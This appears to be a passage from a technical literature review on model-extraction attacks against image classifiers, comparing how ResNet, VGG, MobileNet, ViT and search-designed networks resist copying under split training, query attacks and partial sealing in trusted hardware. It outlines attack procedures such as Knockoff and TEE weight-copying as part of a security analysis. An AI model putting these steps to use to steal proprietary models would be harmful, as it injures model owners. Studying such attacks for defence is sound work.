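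A surrogate can also score low because its training converges poorly. Yosinski and colleagues trained their plain network on progressively smaller portions of ImageNet. Its accuracy fell from 55.2% with up to 1,300 images per class to 38.4% with 250, and to chance with 100, where training converged poorly. The Train-ME attacker also has 100 images per class on CIFAR-10. That task is easier and has far fewer classes, but the example shows that a surrogate's accuracy can collapse abruptly when the training settings don't suit a small dataset. Yosinski's network was a plain one with standard convolutions, so such failures aren't specific to ResNets or MobileNets.

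There is little evidence on separable convolutions specifically. GM-ME succeeded on MobileNetV2, so an attacker can learn these layers given enough information. GM-ME used about 50,000 images from CIFAR-100 and received a whole gradient for each query, whereas Train-ME had 1,000 images with one label each. Craft-ME and GAN-ME can also produce large numbers of images but did much worse than GM-ME, so the quality of their artificial images is a more likely obstacle than the number.

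### Skip connections and the attacker's gradients

The explanations so far concern how much the attacker has to learn. Skip connections also change what the attacker receives from the server. The derivative of a residual block is I + ∂F/∂h, where I is the identity, so the gradient that reaches the cut through two hidden blocks is

(I + A₁)ᵀ(I + A₂)ᵀg = g + A₁ᵀg + A₂ᵀg + A₁ᵀA₂ᵀg

where A₁ and A₂ are the derivatives of F₁ and F₂, and g is the gradient where it leaves the final layers. (This ignores the ReLU after each addition.) The first term arrives unchanged by either block. In a plain network only the last term exists, and every hidden layer has altered it.

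Short paths can dominate this sum. In their 54-block network, Veit and colleagues found that the gradient along a path shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks in the path. Almost all of the total gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which made up only 0.45% of all paths.

This should help the attacker with gradient matching. If the corrections inside a surrogate's blocks start out small, its gradients at the cut depend mainly on its final layers, so the attacker can fit those layers first and the blocks afterwards. A plain surrogate starts with a product of several random matrices, and every layer has to change before its gradients match.

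Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, found that attackers can exploit the skip part of the gradient for another purpose. They made adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them, on one network and tested whether these also fooled another. Their method multiplies the gradient by a factor γ below 1 each time it passes back through the inside of a block:

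(I + γA₁)ᵀ(I + γA₂)ᵀg

With γ = 0.5, the share of examples that fooled an Inception V3 network changed as follows:

| Network used to make the examples | Ordinary gradient | More weight on skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.23% | 28.92% |
| ResNet-34 | 24.38% | 43.43% |
| ResNet-152 | 26.56% | 44.84% |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.01% | 65.48% |

(DenseNet-201 connects each layer to many later ones.) Wu and colleagues believe that skip connections expose low-level information that different networks have in common.

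This evidence is only indirect for extraction. Wu and colleagues had the complete network they used to make the examples, so they could weaken one part of its gradient. A client receives only the sum of the parts and can't separate them without knowing the hidden weights. Information that many networks share may also be less useful to a thief, because it could be excellent for fooling a second network but reveal little about the weights of the first.

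On a fixed victim with five hidden units, Craft-ME and GAN-ME both did far worse on MobileNetV2 than on VGG-11, although both use gradients to make images and direct gradients should have helped them too. Gradients that quickly lead to a low loss may produce images that score well on the victim without resembling real ones. If so, skip connections help only some gradient-based attacks.

### What accounts for gradient matching on MobileNetV2?

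Of the five explanations, only direct gradients would make MobileNetV2 weak against GM-ME in particular. Unfinished features and a close fit between layers would make the task harder for any attack. Redundancy in VGG-11 would help an attacker on that network, although GM-ME would still have to match gradients that the redundant layers affect. A need for more data is compatible with the result, because GM-ME gets much more information than Train-ME, but it doesn't explain why GM-ME did worse on VGG-11.

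With 100,000 queries, the attacker receives about 170 numbers for every hidden weight in MobileNetV2 and 39 in VGG-11. Both should be more than enough information, and the failure of the wider VGG-11 surrogate suggests that the difficulty lies in minimising the loss.

VGG-11's results on CIFAR-100 show where the difficulty begins. The victim's accuracy there was 68.64%.

| Hidden units of VGG-11 | Convolutions among them | GM-ME accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
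|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 68.76% |
| 3 | 0 | 68.40% |
| 4 | 1 | 57.87% |
| 5 | 2 | 1.28% |

GM-ME copied the three fully connected layers almost perfectly, lost about 11 points when the server also hid one convolution, and failed completely when it hid two. On MobileNetV2 and CIFAR-10, hiding five units instead of three lowered the score by only one point. The two extra units are blocks with skip connections, as the hypothesis would require.

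Skip connections explain the result for the first three units less well. In the original MobileNetV2, these units contain no skip connection, but they include a depthwise convolution and two 1×1 convolutions inside a block, plus another 1×1 convolution after it. GM-ME still came within a point of the victim. If Li and colleagues kept the original block, something other than skip connections must be making gradient matching easier. Pooling is one candidate. The hidden part of VGG-11 ends its convolutions with max-pooling, which sends the gradient back only to the largest value in each square, so the surrogate's largest values must be in the same positions as the victim's. MobileNetV2 uses average pooling instead, which spreads the gradient evenly. Its blocks also end without a non-linear function, and its standard design rescales activations after every convolution, which generally makes training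 more stable.

Most plausibly, then, MobileNetV2 is harder to relearn from a few labelled images or from artificial ones because it has less redundancy after the cut, while its gradients are easier to match because of its skip connections or its smoother final layers. Running GM-ME on ResNet-20 and on the same network without skip connections could show which of these makes the gradients easier to match, since both versions end with average pooling. If GM-ME copied ResNet-20 well but failed on the other version, skip connections would be a weakness against this attack.

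## Does the victim's architecture matter when a whole network is copied through queries?

A client in split training already has some of the victim's layers and receives gradients at the point where the network is split. Most attackers have neither, so they can only query a trained network and train a surrogate on its predictions.

For such an attacker, the victim's architecture matters only through its effect on the victim's outputs. If a VGG and a ResNet gave identical probabilities for every image, the attacker could not tell them apart through prediction queries, and both would be equally hard to copy. Several possible reasons for the split-network ranking therefore don't apply here, including the position of the cut, the quality of the client's features and the form of the gradients. Residual networks could still be harder to copy if they tend to learn functions that are harder to imitate.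 Testing this requires several victims and a fixed surrogate, and few studies have that design.

### Most studies change the copy, not the victim

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity*, attacked one ResNet-34 victim with six kinds of surrogate. Their attacker had no images and used a generator to produce 20 million queries. The victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.0%. A ResNet-34 surrogate reached 89.1%, MobileNetV2 85.3% and VGG-16 78.9%, even though it had 134 million parameters to MobileNetV2's 2.3 million. VGG-16 also came last under the three other attacks they tried.

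This result is about using a VGG as the surrogate, not about copying one. In the split experiments, the surrogate had the same design as the victim, so a VGG's weakness as a surrogate should have made VGG-11 harder to copy, but it was still the easiest network to copy.

The surrogate's design seems to matter much less if the attacker has suitable images. In *DeepTracer* (2025), the attacker queried a VGG-like victim with CIFAR-10 images. Surrogates ranging from AlexNet, a plain network from 2012, to the very deep DenseNet-161 reached 81.2% to 83.3%, and a surrogate with the victim's own design reached 83.5%.

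Studies still commonly keep the victim's architecture fixed. *DiMEx* (2026), an attack that finds good queries with an image generator, uses ResNet-34 as its standard victim and ResNet-18 as its surrogate.

Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *ES Attack*, changed both sides. Their attacker starts from random noise and alternates between training the surrogate and using the surrogate's gradients to make better images. On CIFAR-10 they got these extraction accuracies:

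| Victim | ResNet-18 surrogate | ResNet-34 surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (91.12%) | 84.60% | 82.54% |
| ResNet-34 (91.93%) | 62.73% | 80.79% |

Only the victim changes within a column. With the small surrogate, the attacker scored 22 points lower against the deeper victim, but with the large surrogate the drop was less than two points. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the difference in size between the victim and the surrogate. On SVHN, all four combinations of victim and surrogate scored within 1.5 points of each other.

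The 22-point drop may have more to do with that attack than with ResNet-34. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, also copied both networks with a ResNet-18 surrogate, and their attacker saw only labels. With synthetic images, the copy of ResNet-34 reached 84.51% and the copy of ResNet-18 reached 85.92%. With images from 40 unrelated CIFAR-100 classes, the copy of ResNet-34 was better, at 92.06% compared with 90.51%.

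Sanyal and colleagues also attacked AlexNet. With synthetic images, the copy reached 80% of the victim's accuracy, compared with 92% for ResNet-18, so the plain network was harder to copy. But the gap could be because the surrogate was a half-size version of AlexNet, or because the AlexNet victim was much less accurate (82.52%) than the ResNet-18 victim.

### Larger collections of victims

In *ML-Doctor*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) trained 20 victim models, using five architectures on each of four datasets. AlexNet, VGG-19 and a small network with two convolutional layers are plain networks, ResNet-18 has skip connections, and Xception has both skip connections and separable convolutions. The attacker queried each victim with images from the same source as its training data, then trained a surrogate with the same architecture on the probabilities it returned. The researchers ran every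 attack ten times.

*ML-Doctor* found no clear relation between the victim's complexity and how easily it could be stolen. The dataset had a large effect. For ResNet-18, fidelity was 92.7% on Fashion-MNIST but 52.4% on STL10, a small dataset of varied objects. Overfitted victims, which are more accurate on their training images than on new ones, were also harder to steal. The paper's explanation is that an overfitted victim has memorised images the attacker doesn't have.

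All 20 victims classified every training image correctly, so the gap between training and test accuracy is 100% minus the test accuracy, and the most overfitted victims are also the least accurate. The gap depends far more on the dataset than on the architecture. It averages about 10 points on Fashion-MNIST and 46 on STL10, while the five architectures never differ by more than seven points on the same dataset. ResNet-18 and VGG-19 are within two points of each other on three of the four datasets.

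A second experiment, which varied how long the victim trained on two face datasets, provides better evidence on overfitting. The victim became harder to steal as training increased from 10 to 100 epochs, with the dataset and architecture unchanged.

The experiments found no clear relation between a victim's architecture and how well it was copied, but they may have missed one because each surrogate had the same architecture as its victim. An architecture that made a victim easy to imitate could also have made its surrogate learn badly, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

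Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SecurityNet*, avoided this by using the same surrogate design, ResNet-18, for 389 publicly available victims. By default, the attacker could query with half of the victim's training images. The more accurate the victim, the less accurate the copy:

| Dataset | Correlation between victim's and copy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| SVHN | −0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.69 |
| ImageNet | −0.84 |
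| CIFAR-100 | −0.87 |

For most ImageNet victims with an accuracy above 75%, the copy's accuracy was at most 40%. The copy of RegNetY-320, a residual network with about 145 million parameters, reached only 25.6%.

This correlation with accuracy is consistent with the claim about residual networks, which are usually more accurate than VGGs. But the most accurate public models also tend to be newer, and many are larger, so the correlation doesn't establish which of these properties makes a victim harder to copy.

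The surrogates, which Zhang, Li and colleagues trained for 30 epochs, may also have had too little training. They averaged 36.3% accuracy on ImageNet, whereas the 18-layer ResNet of He and colleagues reached about 72% with the full training set and the true labels. When Zhang, Li and colleagues switched to a larger surrogate, accuracy fell by another 5.8 points on SVHN, 29.0 on CIFAR-10 and 47.3 on CIFAR-100. A larger network can usually represent more, so drops this large suggest that the training didn't suit it.

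The correlation also changed sign for badly trained victims. Among the less accurate CIFAR-10 models from security research, the copy's accuracy rose with the victim's, with a correlation of 0.998. This helps reconcile the results with *ML-Doctor*, whose least accurate victims were the hardest to steal.

### A plain victim and a residual victim, copied in the same way

*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) provides a closer comparison, with three CIFAR-10 victims. SimpleNet, a plain convolutional network with about 5 million parameters, was trained from scratch and reached 91.76% accuracy. The other two were ResNet-34s with about 21 million parameters. The one trained from scratch reached 93.61%, and the one initialized with ImageNet weights reached 97.14%.

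The table shows fidelities for an attacker who received only labels. Within each row, the surrogate and the 45,000 query images stay the same, and only the victim changes. CINIC-10 is a harder dataset with the same ten classes, and the artificial images come from an image generator.

| Surrogate and query images | SimpleNet victim | ResNet-34 from scratch | ResNet-34 from ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
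| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.71% | 93.40% | 95.44% |
| ResNet-18, CINIC-10 | 87.83% | 89.64% | 91.76% |
| ResNet-18, artificial | 78.78% | 77.28% | 74.00% |
| SimpleNet, CIFAR-10 | 90.61% | 91.41% | 90.33% |
| SimpleNet, artificial | 68.35% | 68.34% | 51.01% |

In the attacks with more queries, the plain victim and the residual victim trained from scratch differ by at most two percentage points, and neither is consistently easier to copy. With fewer queries, the gap is sometimes larger. For example, with 10,000 artificial images and a SimpleNet surrogate, fidelity was 48.61% for the plain victim and 43.49% for the residual one.

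How the victim was trained can matter much more than its architecture. With a SimpleNet surrogate and artificial images, the two ResNet-34 victims differ by 17 points.

The CIFAR-10 rows are weaker evidence about the victims than they appear, because the attacker queries each victim with the images that victim was trained on. A well-trained victim presumably labels nearly all of these correctly, so training a surrogate on its labels is almost the same as training it on the true ones. The accuracies fit this explanation. The ResNet-18 surrogate reached 95.28% with SimpleNet's labels and 95.29% with labels from the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, and the surrogate trained on SimpleNet's labels was clearly more accurate than SimpleNet itself.

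Oliynyk and colleagues argue that a victim's accuracy limits the fidelity of its copies, because surrogates reproduce the victim's mistakes much less reliably than its correct answers. If A is the victim's accuracy, c is the rate of agreement where the victim is right and w the rate where it is wrong, then

fidelity = A·c + (1 − A)·w

For the ResNet-34 trained from scratch and a surrogate of the same design, c was 98.4% and w was 21.1%. As long as c is larger than w, a more accurate victim gives higher fidelity even if the surrogate imitates it no better. A residual victim may therefore get slightly higher fidelity than a plain one just because it makes fewer mistakes.

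Agreement can exceed the victim's accuracy, though. A ResNet-34 surrogate agreed with SimpleNet on 91.95% of the test images, slightly more than SimpleNet's accuracy of 91.76%. In the 2024 attack by Liu, Wen and colleagues, where the attacker saw probabilities, a copy agreed with a victim trained on celebrity faces on 85.3% of images, while the victim's accuracy was 76.9%.

### Deeper victims and stronger surrogates

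*Examining the Threat Landscape* (Raj and Varma, 2025) compared four ResNets with vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other. Like ResNets, ViTs have skip connections in every block. All the victims started from public weights, and the attacker labelled up to 5,000 ImageNet images with the victim's outputs. The surrogate was ViT-L/16, a large transformer, and the attacker trained only its last layer.

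The owner can adapt public weights in two ways, by training only the last layer or by training all of them. Fidelity depended on this choice as well as on the victim's design:

| Victim | CIFAR-10, last layer trained | CIFAR-10, all layers trained | Indoor-67, all layers trained | Caltech-256, all layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 73.20% | 90.89% | 41.27% | 44.58% |
| ResNet-34 | 77.85% | 93.96% | 41.42% | 52.78% |
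| ResNet-50 | 71.56% | 93.80% | 48.28% | 60.23% |
| ResNet-101 | 75.39% | 93.10% | 49.48% | 61.67% |
| ViT-S/16 | 82.31% | 94.01% | 55.97% | 62.25% |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.10% | 91.06% | 53.96% | 56.98% |

(Indoor-67 contains 67 kinds of room and other indoor scenes, and Caltech-256 contains 256 kinds of object.)

With this strong surrogate, deeper ResNets were not harder to copy. On the two datasets with many classes, fidelity rose with depth when the owner trained all the layers. ViTs were clearly easier to copy than ResNets when the owner trained only the last layer, but on CIFAR-10 this difference disappeared when the owner trained all the layers.

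A weak surrogate copies a powerful victim less faithfully than a stronger surrogate does. When Raj and Varma copied a ViT-B/16 whose owner had trained only the last layer for Indoor-67, a ResNet-34 surrogate reached a fidelity of 25.44% and a ViT-L/16 surrogate reached 46.79%. For the smaller victims on Indoor-67 and Caltech-256, the ResNet-34 surrogate did as well as the transformers or better. So a victim can look resistant because the attacker chose too weak a surrogate. This may have happened when Yuan and colleagues used a ResNet-18 surrogate to copy a ResNet-34 victim.

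It is hard to attribute these differences to architecture because the models' pretraining also differed. The ResNets had learned from 1.2 million ImageNet images, while the ViTs and the surrogate had learned from a larger version with 14 million. Raj and Varma think ViTs are vulnerable because the victim and surrogate share features from pretraining.

A test in Raj and Varma's supplement resembles a split network. The victim and surrogate have the same architecture, start from the same public weights, and train only the last layer, so the attacker in effect already has every other layer. On CIFAR-10, fidelity was still only 69.42% for ResNet-18 but 94.68% for ViT-L/16. Since only one layer was missing in every case, the depth of the hidden part can't explain the gap. Their plots suggest that the features reaching the last layer already separated the classes well in the ViT, but less clearly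 in the ResNet. This is consistent with the idea that the hidden part is harder to copy when the features at the cut are unfinished.

### Networks designed by a search program

Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, compared hand-designed networks with networks found by *neural architecture search*, in which a program looks for a good architecture. The search methods they studied build a small module called a *cell* from a set of operations, then stack many copies of it. The operations include skip connections and three sizes of separable convolution, so the networks can combine the two main components of MobileNetV2.

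Ten of their victims came from such methods, including DARTS and ENAS. The seven hand-designed victims included VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. Pang and colleagues trained all 17 with the same settings for 600 epochs, then copied them with an established attack called Knockoff. It works like this:

1. The attacker sends an image and receives the victim's probabilities for all classes.
2. They train the surrogate to give the same probabilities.
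3. They choose further images, preferring ones that the victim is certain about, that cover different classes, and on which the victim and surrogate disagree.

Pang and colleagues measured success by the average cross-entropy between the victim's and surrogate's predictions on the test images. If the victim gives class k the probability pₖ and the surrogate gives it qₖ, the cross-entropy for one image is

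−Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

A lower value means a better copy. With 8,000 queries on CIFAR-10, they got the following values:

| Victim | ResNet surrogate | DenseNet surrogate | DARTS surrogate | ENAS surrogate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 1.286 | 1.509 | 1.377 | 1.455 | 1.407 |
| DenseNet | 1.288 | 1.245 | 1.231 | 1.381 | 1.286 |
| DARTS | 1.272 | 1.115 | 1.172 | 1.125 | 1.171 |
| ENAS | 1.259 | 1.050 | 1.115 | 1.151 | 1.144 |

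The table pairs every victim with every surrogate, so it separates their effects better than most studies do. In each column, the two automatically designed victims have lower values than the two hand-designed ones. The averages differ by 0.26 between the easiest and hardest victims, but by only about 0.05 across the four surrogates, so the victim made more difference here than the surrogate.

The victim's architecture makes little difference when the surrogate is a ResNet: the values for all four victims lie between 1.259 and 1.288. With a DenseNet surrogate, they range from 1.050 to 1.509, so an attacker who used only ResNets would underestimate how much the victim's architecture matters.

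ResNet was the hardest victim to copy on average, but all four networks in the table have skip connections, so the result can't show whether skip connections make a network harder to copy. Pang and colleagues included VGG in a second comparison, where the surrogate had the same design as the victim. They found that the automatically designed networks were generally easier to copy than the hand-designed ones and varied much less. They give the individual results only in a chart and don't compare VGG with ResNet in their discussion.

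The choice of measure also complicates the comparison between victims. The cross-entropy is the sum of two parts:

−Σₖ pₖ log qₖ = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ + Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ)

Only the second part depends on the surrogate, because the first is the victim's own uncertainty, which remains even if the copy is perfect. Suppose one victim gives three classes the probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and another gives them (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). With natural logarithms, perfect copies of the two would score 0.11 and 0.80. The victim with less confident predictions would therefore look harder to copy, even if both copies were exact.

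A single confident mistake also adds a lot to the average. If the victim is certain about every image, and a surrogate agrees with it perfectly on 85% but gives the victim's class a probability of 0.001 on the other 15%, the average is 1.04, close to the best value in the table. The values therefore can't be converted into fidelity, and Pang and colleagues don't report fidelity or extraction accuracy for this attack.

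### Does a smooth loss surface make a network easier to copy?

Pang and colleagues attribute their result to how the search works. Training every candidate fully would take too long, so the search judges candidates early. DARTS, for example, approximates a candidate's full training with a single training step. The search therefore favours designs that learn quickly at the start. According to Pang and colleagues, these designs have a smooth loss surface, which lets an attacker imitate them with fewer queries.

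The loss surface is smooth if the gradient changes slowly as the weights θ change. Formally, there is a small constant K such that

‖∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)‖ ≤ K‖θ − θ′‖

for any two settings θ and θ′ of the weights. K is hard to measure in a real network. Pang and colleagues instead moved the trained weights along two random directions and plotted the loss. The surface was flatter for DARTS and ENAS than for ResNet and DenseNet.

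Smoothness in the weights can't help a query attacker by itself, because it can change while the outputs stay the same. For example, multiplying the weights into a ReLU neuron by a positive constant and dividing the weights out of it by the same constant leaves every prediction unchanged, but makes the loss more sensitive to some weights and less to others. The argument therefore holds only if the victim is smooth with respect to its *input*.

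Pang and colleagues offer a theorem for this step, which states that if the loss is smooth in the weights with constant K, and the weights are suitably normalised, the loss is smooth in the input with constant K/√n, where n is the number of input values. The proof does not establish this, for two reasons.

The proof confuses how fast the gradient changes with how large it is. From the smoothness assumption, it concludes that the gradient is never larger than K. The function 5b is a counterexample because its gradient is 5 everywhere, which satisfies the assumption even when K is zero. The proof then ends with a limit on the size of the gradient with respect to the input, but presents it as a limit on how fast that gradient changes.

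The factor 1/√n is also wrong. It depends on the claim that if the squares of a row of weights sum to 1, their absolute values sum to at most 1/√n. For the row (0.707, −0.707), the squares sum to 1 and n is 2, so the limit would be 0.707, but the absolute values sum to 1.414.

A weaker version can be saved. If the first layer computes Ax + b, then changing the input by d has the same effect as changing the bias by Ad. Smoothness in the bias therefore carries over to the input:

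‖∇ₓL(x) − ∇ₓL(x′)‖ ≤ K‖A‖²·‖x − x′‖

But this works only for a fully connected first layer, where each output has its own bias. The networks in the study begin with a convolution, which uses the same bias at every position and so can't reproduce every change in the input. Even where the inequality holds, a network with a small K and a large ‖A‖ may be less smooth in the input than one with a larger K.

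Pang and colleagues also plotted the loss around randomly chosen images, and it was again smoother for DARTS and ENAS than for ResNet and DenseNet. These plots support this step better than the theorem does.

The last step is that a victim that responds smoothly to its input is easier to fit from a limited number of queries. This is plausible, since a few height measurements describe a gentle slope better than a rocky one. But the plots show only the neighbourhood of single images, while 8,000 query images are usually far apart. A network could respond smoothly around each image and still have complicated boundaries between them. A better test would relate the measured smoothness of all 17 victims to how well they were copied, but Pang and colleagues don't report one.

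They also found that the two groups differ in *gradient variance*, E‖g − E[g]‖², which measures how much the gradient g varies across training examples (E is the average over examples). Before training, it was more than a hundred times smaller for the automatically designed networks than for the hand-designed ones. During training, it grew for the automatically designed networks but changed little for the others. Their explanation of model copying relies on smoothness alone. A query attacker never receives the victim's gradients, so gradient variance could affect copying only indirectly.

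Skip connections exist to make deep networks easier to train, and Pang and colleagues associate easy training with smooth loss surfaces. If smoothness did make networks easier to copy, then by their argument a residual network should be easier to copy than a plain network of the same depth.

### Deeper cells and fewer skip connections

Pang and colleagues also changed the DARTS cell directly, which is the nearest thing in these studies to a controlled test of skip connections. In one variant, they rewired the cell to make it deeper, so that data passes through more operations in a row. In another, they kept the wiring but replaced the skip connections with 3×3 convolutions. A third variant had both changes. (They give the depth of the original cell as two in one place and three in another. The deeper cell has a depth of five.)

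On CIFAR-10, the deeper cell made the network significantly more resistant to extraction. Replacing the skip connections as well added only a marginal improvement. Pang and colleagues plotted these results without listing the values, but they give numbers for other attacks. When an attacker altered images to make the network choose the class it considered least likely, the success rate changed as follows:

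| Version of DARTS | Success of altered images |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% |
| Deeper cell | 72.7% |
| Skip connections replaced | 75.0% |
| Both changes | 65.6% |

Both changes helped against that attack, while depth mattered much more for resisting extraction. However, the deeper versions were harder to train on data with some wrong labels and lost more accuracy on it.

Removing skip connections slightly improved resistance to extraction, which is weak evidence against the idea that they protect a network. Pang and colleagues replaced each skip connection with a convolution, which adds weights and computation, so the improvement may come from the convolutions. Data could also still bypass a cell in the modified network, because each DARTS cell takes input from two earlier cells. In ResNet-20, by contrast, removing the skip connections leaves a single chain of layers.

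The larger effect of depth may come partly from the surrogate. If the surrogate had the same cell as the victim, as in the main comparison, a deeper cell also made the surrogate harder to train. Copying all four versions with one fixed surrogate would show whether the victim itself had become harder to imitate.

Depth could still help explain the ranking of the split networks, since the server kept almost twice as many layers of ResNet-20 as of VGG-11. If depth makes copying harder, ResNet-20 could have resisted extraction better than VGG-11 even if its skip connections gave no protection or made it slightly easier to copy.

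## Does the same ranking appear when networks are split in other ways?

An attacker can get part of a network in at least two other ways. On a phone, the user may be able to read every layer except those the vendor has locked inside secure hardware. In split learning, the server may try to copy the clients' early layers, which is the reverse of the attack that ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2 resisted better than VGG-11. If residual networks are harder to complete in general, they should also resist these attacks better.

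### Sealing part of a model inside a phone

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a sealed area of a processor with its own memory, which neither the device's owner nor its ordinary software can read. A vendor could run a whole model inside it, but *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports that this can be up to 50 times slower. To reduce the slowdown, a vendor can run only part of the model in the TEE and the rest on the graphics chip, where an attacker can read the weights.

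Zhang and colleagues sorted the published schemes by what they seal, and tested one of each kind:

- the last layers (in the version tested, only the final classification layer)
- the first layers (the first four)
- the weights with the largest absolute values (1% of them)
- randomly chosen layers (20% of them)
- the non-linear steps, with the convolutions left outside in scrambled form

Sealing the last layers comes closest to the split that Li and colleagues attacked in 2023. The attack works like this:

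1. The attacker works out the architecture and downloads a public model with the same design.
2. They copy the victim's exposed weights into it. The sealed layers keep the public model's weights.
3. They query the victim with a few images, fewer than 1% of the number in its training set, and train the copy on the labels that come back.

This attacker has one advantage over the client in Train-ME, because the missing layers start from weights that are already useful, but the attacker also has fewer images.

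The scrambling scheme barely helped, since the attacker could recover 95% of the scrambled weights. For the other four, the next table shows how many points of accuracy the attacker lost compared with a victim that had nothing sealed. The figures are averages over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL10 and UTKFace, a set of face photographs that the networks sort into four racial categories. (The VGGs are versions with batch normalisation, which rescales the activations between layers.)

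| Network | Last layer sealed | First four layers | Largest 1% of weights | Random 20% of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 12.2 | 6.7 |
| VGG-16 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 3.3 | 19.6 | 35.5 | 0.9 |
| VGG-19 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 2.8 |

In most comparisons of ResNet-18 with VGG-16 and ResNet-34 with VGG-19, the attacker lost more on the ResNet. This was true on every dataset for the first four layers and for the largest weights. For the last layer, it was true in seven of eight cases, but the differences were only a few points. Randomly chosen layers showed no clear pattern.

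This is some support for the claim that residual networks are harder to complete, but I would treat the large ResNet-34 figures with caution because they depend heavily on CIFAR-10. There, the copy reached 30.88% with the first four layers sealed and 14.31% with the largest weights sealed. On CIFAR-100, the same two schemes lowered the attacker's accuracy by only about five and six points, respectively. With ten classes, 14% is close to guessing and may mean that the copy's training failed.

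### How much of a ResNet or a VGG has to be sealed?

None of these schemes made stealing nearly as hard as sealing everything would. Zhang and colleagues therefore increased the sealed part until the attacker did no better than with query access alone. They measured its size by the share of the network's computation that takes place inside the sealed area. When they started from the output and worked backwards, they needed these shares:

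| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| ResNet-34 | 80% | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| VGG-19 | 76% | 100% | 100% | 76% |

On CIFAR-100 and STL10, both designs needed the whole network. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 needed slightly more than VGG-19. When measured by fidelity, however, ResNet-34 needed only 55% on CIFAR-10, while VGG-19 still needed 76%, so the ranking depends on the measure.

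UTKFace is the only dataset on which both ResNets needed much less of their computation sealed than the VGGs. But shares of computation exaggerate the difference, because late layers hold many weights and need little computation. In the standard designs, 37% of ResNet-18's computation corresponds to the last three of its eight blocks, which hold about 86% of its weights. For VGG-16, 69% corresponds to nine of its thirteen convolutions, with about 98% of the weights. The ResNets' advantage also depends on the attacker's goal. When Zhang and colleagues used the copy to make altered images that would fool the victim, ResNet-18 needed 48% of its computation sealed on UTKFace, while ResNet-34 and both VGGs needed 100%.

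The other schemes give similar results. Across all four schemes with an adjustable size, there are 32 comparisons between a ResNet and its paired VGG. The two networks needed the same share in 20 comparisons, the ResNet needed less in eight, and the VGG needed less in four. Six of the eight comparisons where the ResNet needed less were on UTKFace.

The query-only baseline may also be too weak. With everything sealed, the attacker's copy reached 19.88% on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18 and 14.62% for VGG-16. Li and colleagues' VGG-11, trained from scratch on 1,000 labelled images, reached about 50%. The attacker here had at most 500 images but started with pretrained weights, so one would expect better than 20%. If a stronger query attack raised the baseline, owners would need to seal less to match it, and the gap between the architectures could change.

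A more basic problem is that the sealing table and the 2023 claim measure different things. The table shows how much of a network must be sealed before an attack gains nothing from the exposed layers, whereas Li and colleagues compared how well the attack worked with part of the network hidden. Two networks could both need 100% sealed and still differ a lot in how well the attack works at 50%. Zhang and colleagues plot the attacker's accuracy against the sealed share for each network, so the data for that comparison exist. They use the curves to argue that no single setting suits every model and dataset, and don't draw a conclusion about ResNets and VGGs.

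The study is weak evidence that ResNets resist extraction better than VGGs when little of the network is sealed. It found no consistent ranking in how much must be sealed for full protection, and it did not include a MobileNet.

Zhang and colleagues say the schemes fail because the owner trains the whole model on private data before deciding what to seal. By then, private information has spread through all the layers. Their alternative, TEESlice, keeps a public network unchanged, trains small additional pieces on the private data and seals those pieces along with the non-linear steps. Against TEESlice, the attacker did about as badly as when everything was sealed. The sealed share was 4% to 5% of the computation for ResNet-18 and under 1% for VGG-16, but this difference doesn't show that VGG is easier to protect, because the public network was a ResNet-18 in both cases. A longer version of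 the paper, *TEESlice* (2024), covers 20 combinations of model and dataset. On average, even the best older scheme for each combination left the attacker's copy 3.85 times as accurate as sealing everything did.

### Later schemes, and a ResNet without its skip connections

*TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested MobileNetV2, two ResNets and a VGG. Its method chooses which blocks of weights to hide. It scores each block by multiplying how much the block's recent updates reduced the training loss by how far the network's attention on the image has shifted from the public model's. The second factor is included because some important weights are not worth hiding, as an attacker may be able to relearn them easily or find nearly the same ones in the public model. Sun and colleagues also noticed that an existing measure of importance often overrated blocks with many weights, which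 is another reason not to judge a hidden part by its size.

*TensorShield* lowered the accuracy of stolen models by 28.54% on average compared with schemes that seal only some layers. That figure combines the networks and compares defences, so it doesn't rank the architectures. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) also describes SecureQNN, which estimates how much effort an attacker needs to build an equally accurate model. Applying a measure like that to matched architectures would be useful here.

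*TBNet* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) appears to show a striking advantage for ResNet-20. Its defence uses two copies of the network, one exposed and one sealed. At each layer, the exposed copy sends its activations to the sealed copy, which adds them to its own and sends nothing back. Training the two copies together moves part of the victim's knowledge into the sealed one. Liu and colleagues then remove the less important channels from both copies, but undo the last round of removal in the exposed copy so that its design no longer matches the sealed one.

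They tested what an attacker gets by taking the exposed copy and using it as it is:

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy of the protected model | Accuracy of the exposed copy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-18 | 90.72% | 69.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 91.68% | 10.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-18 | 68.37% | 42.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 69.49% | 20.29% |

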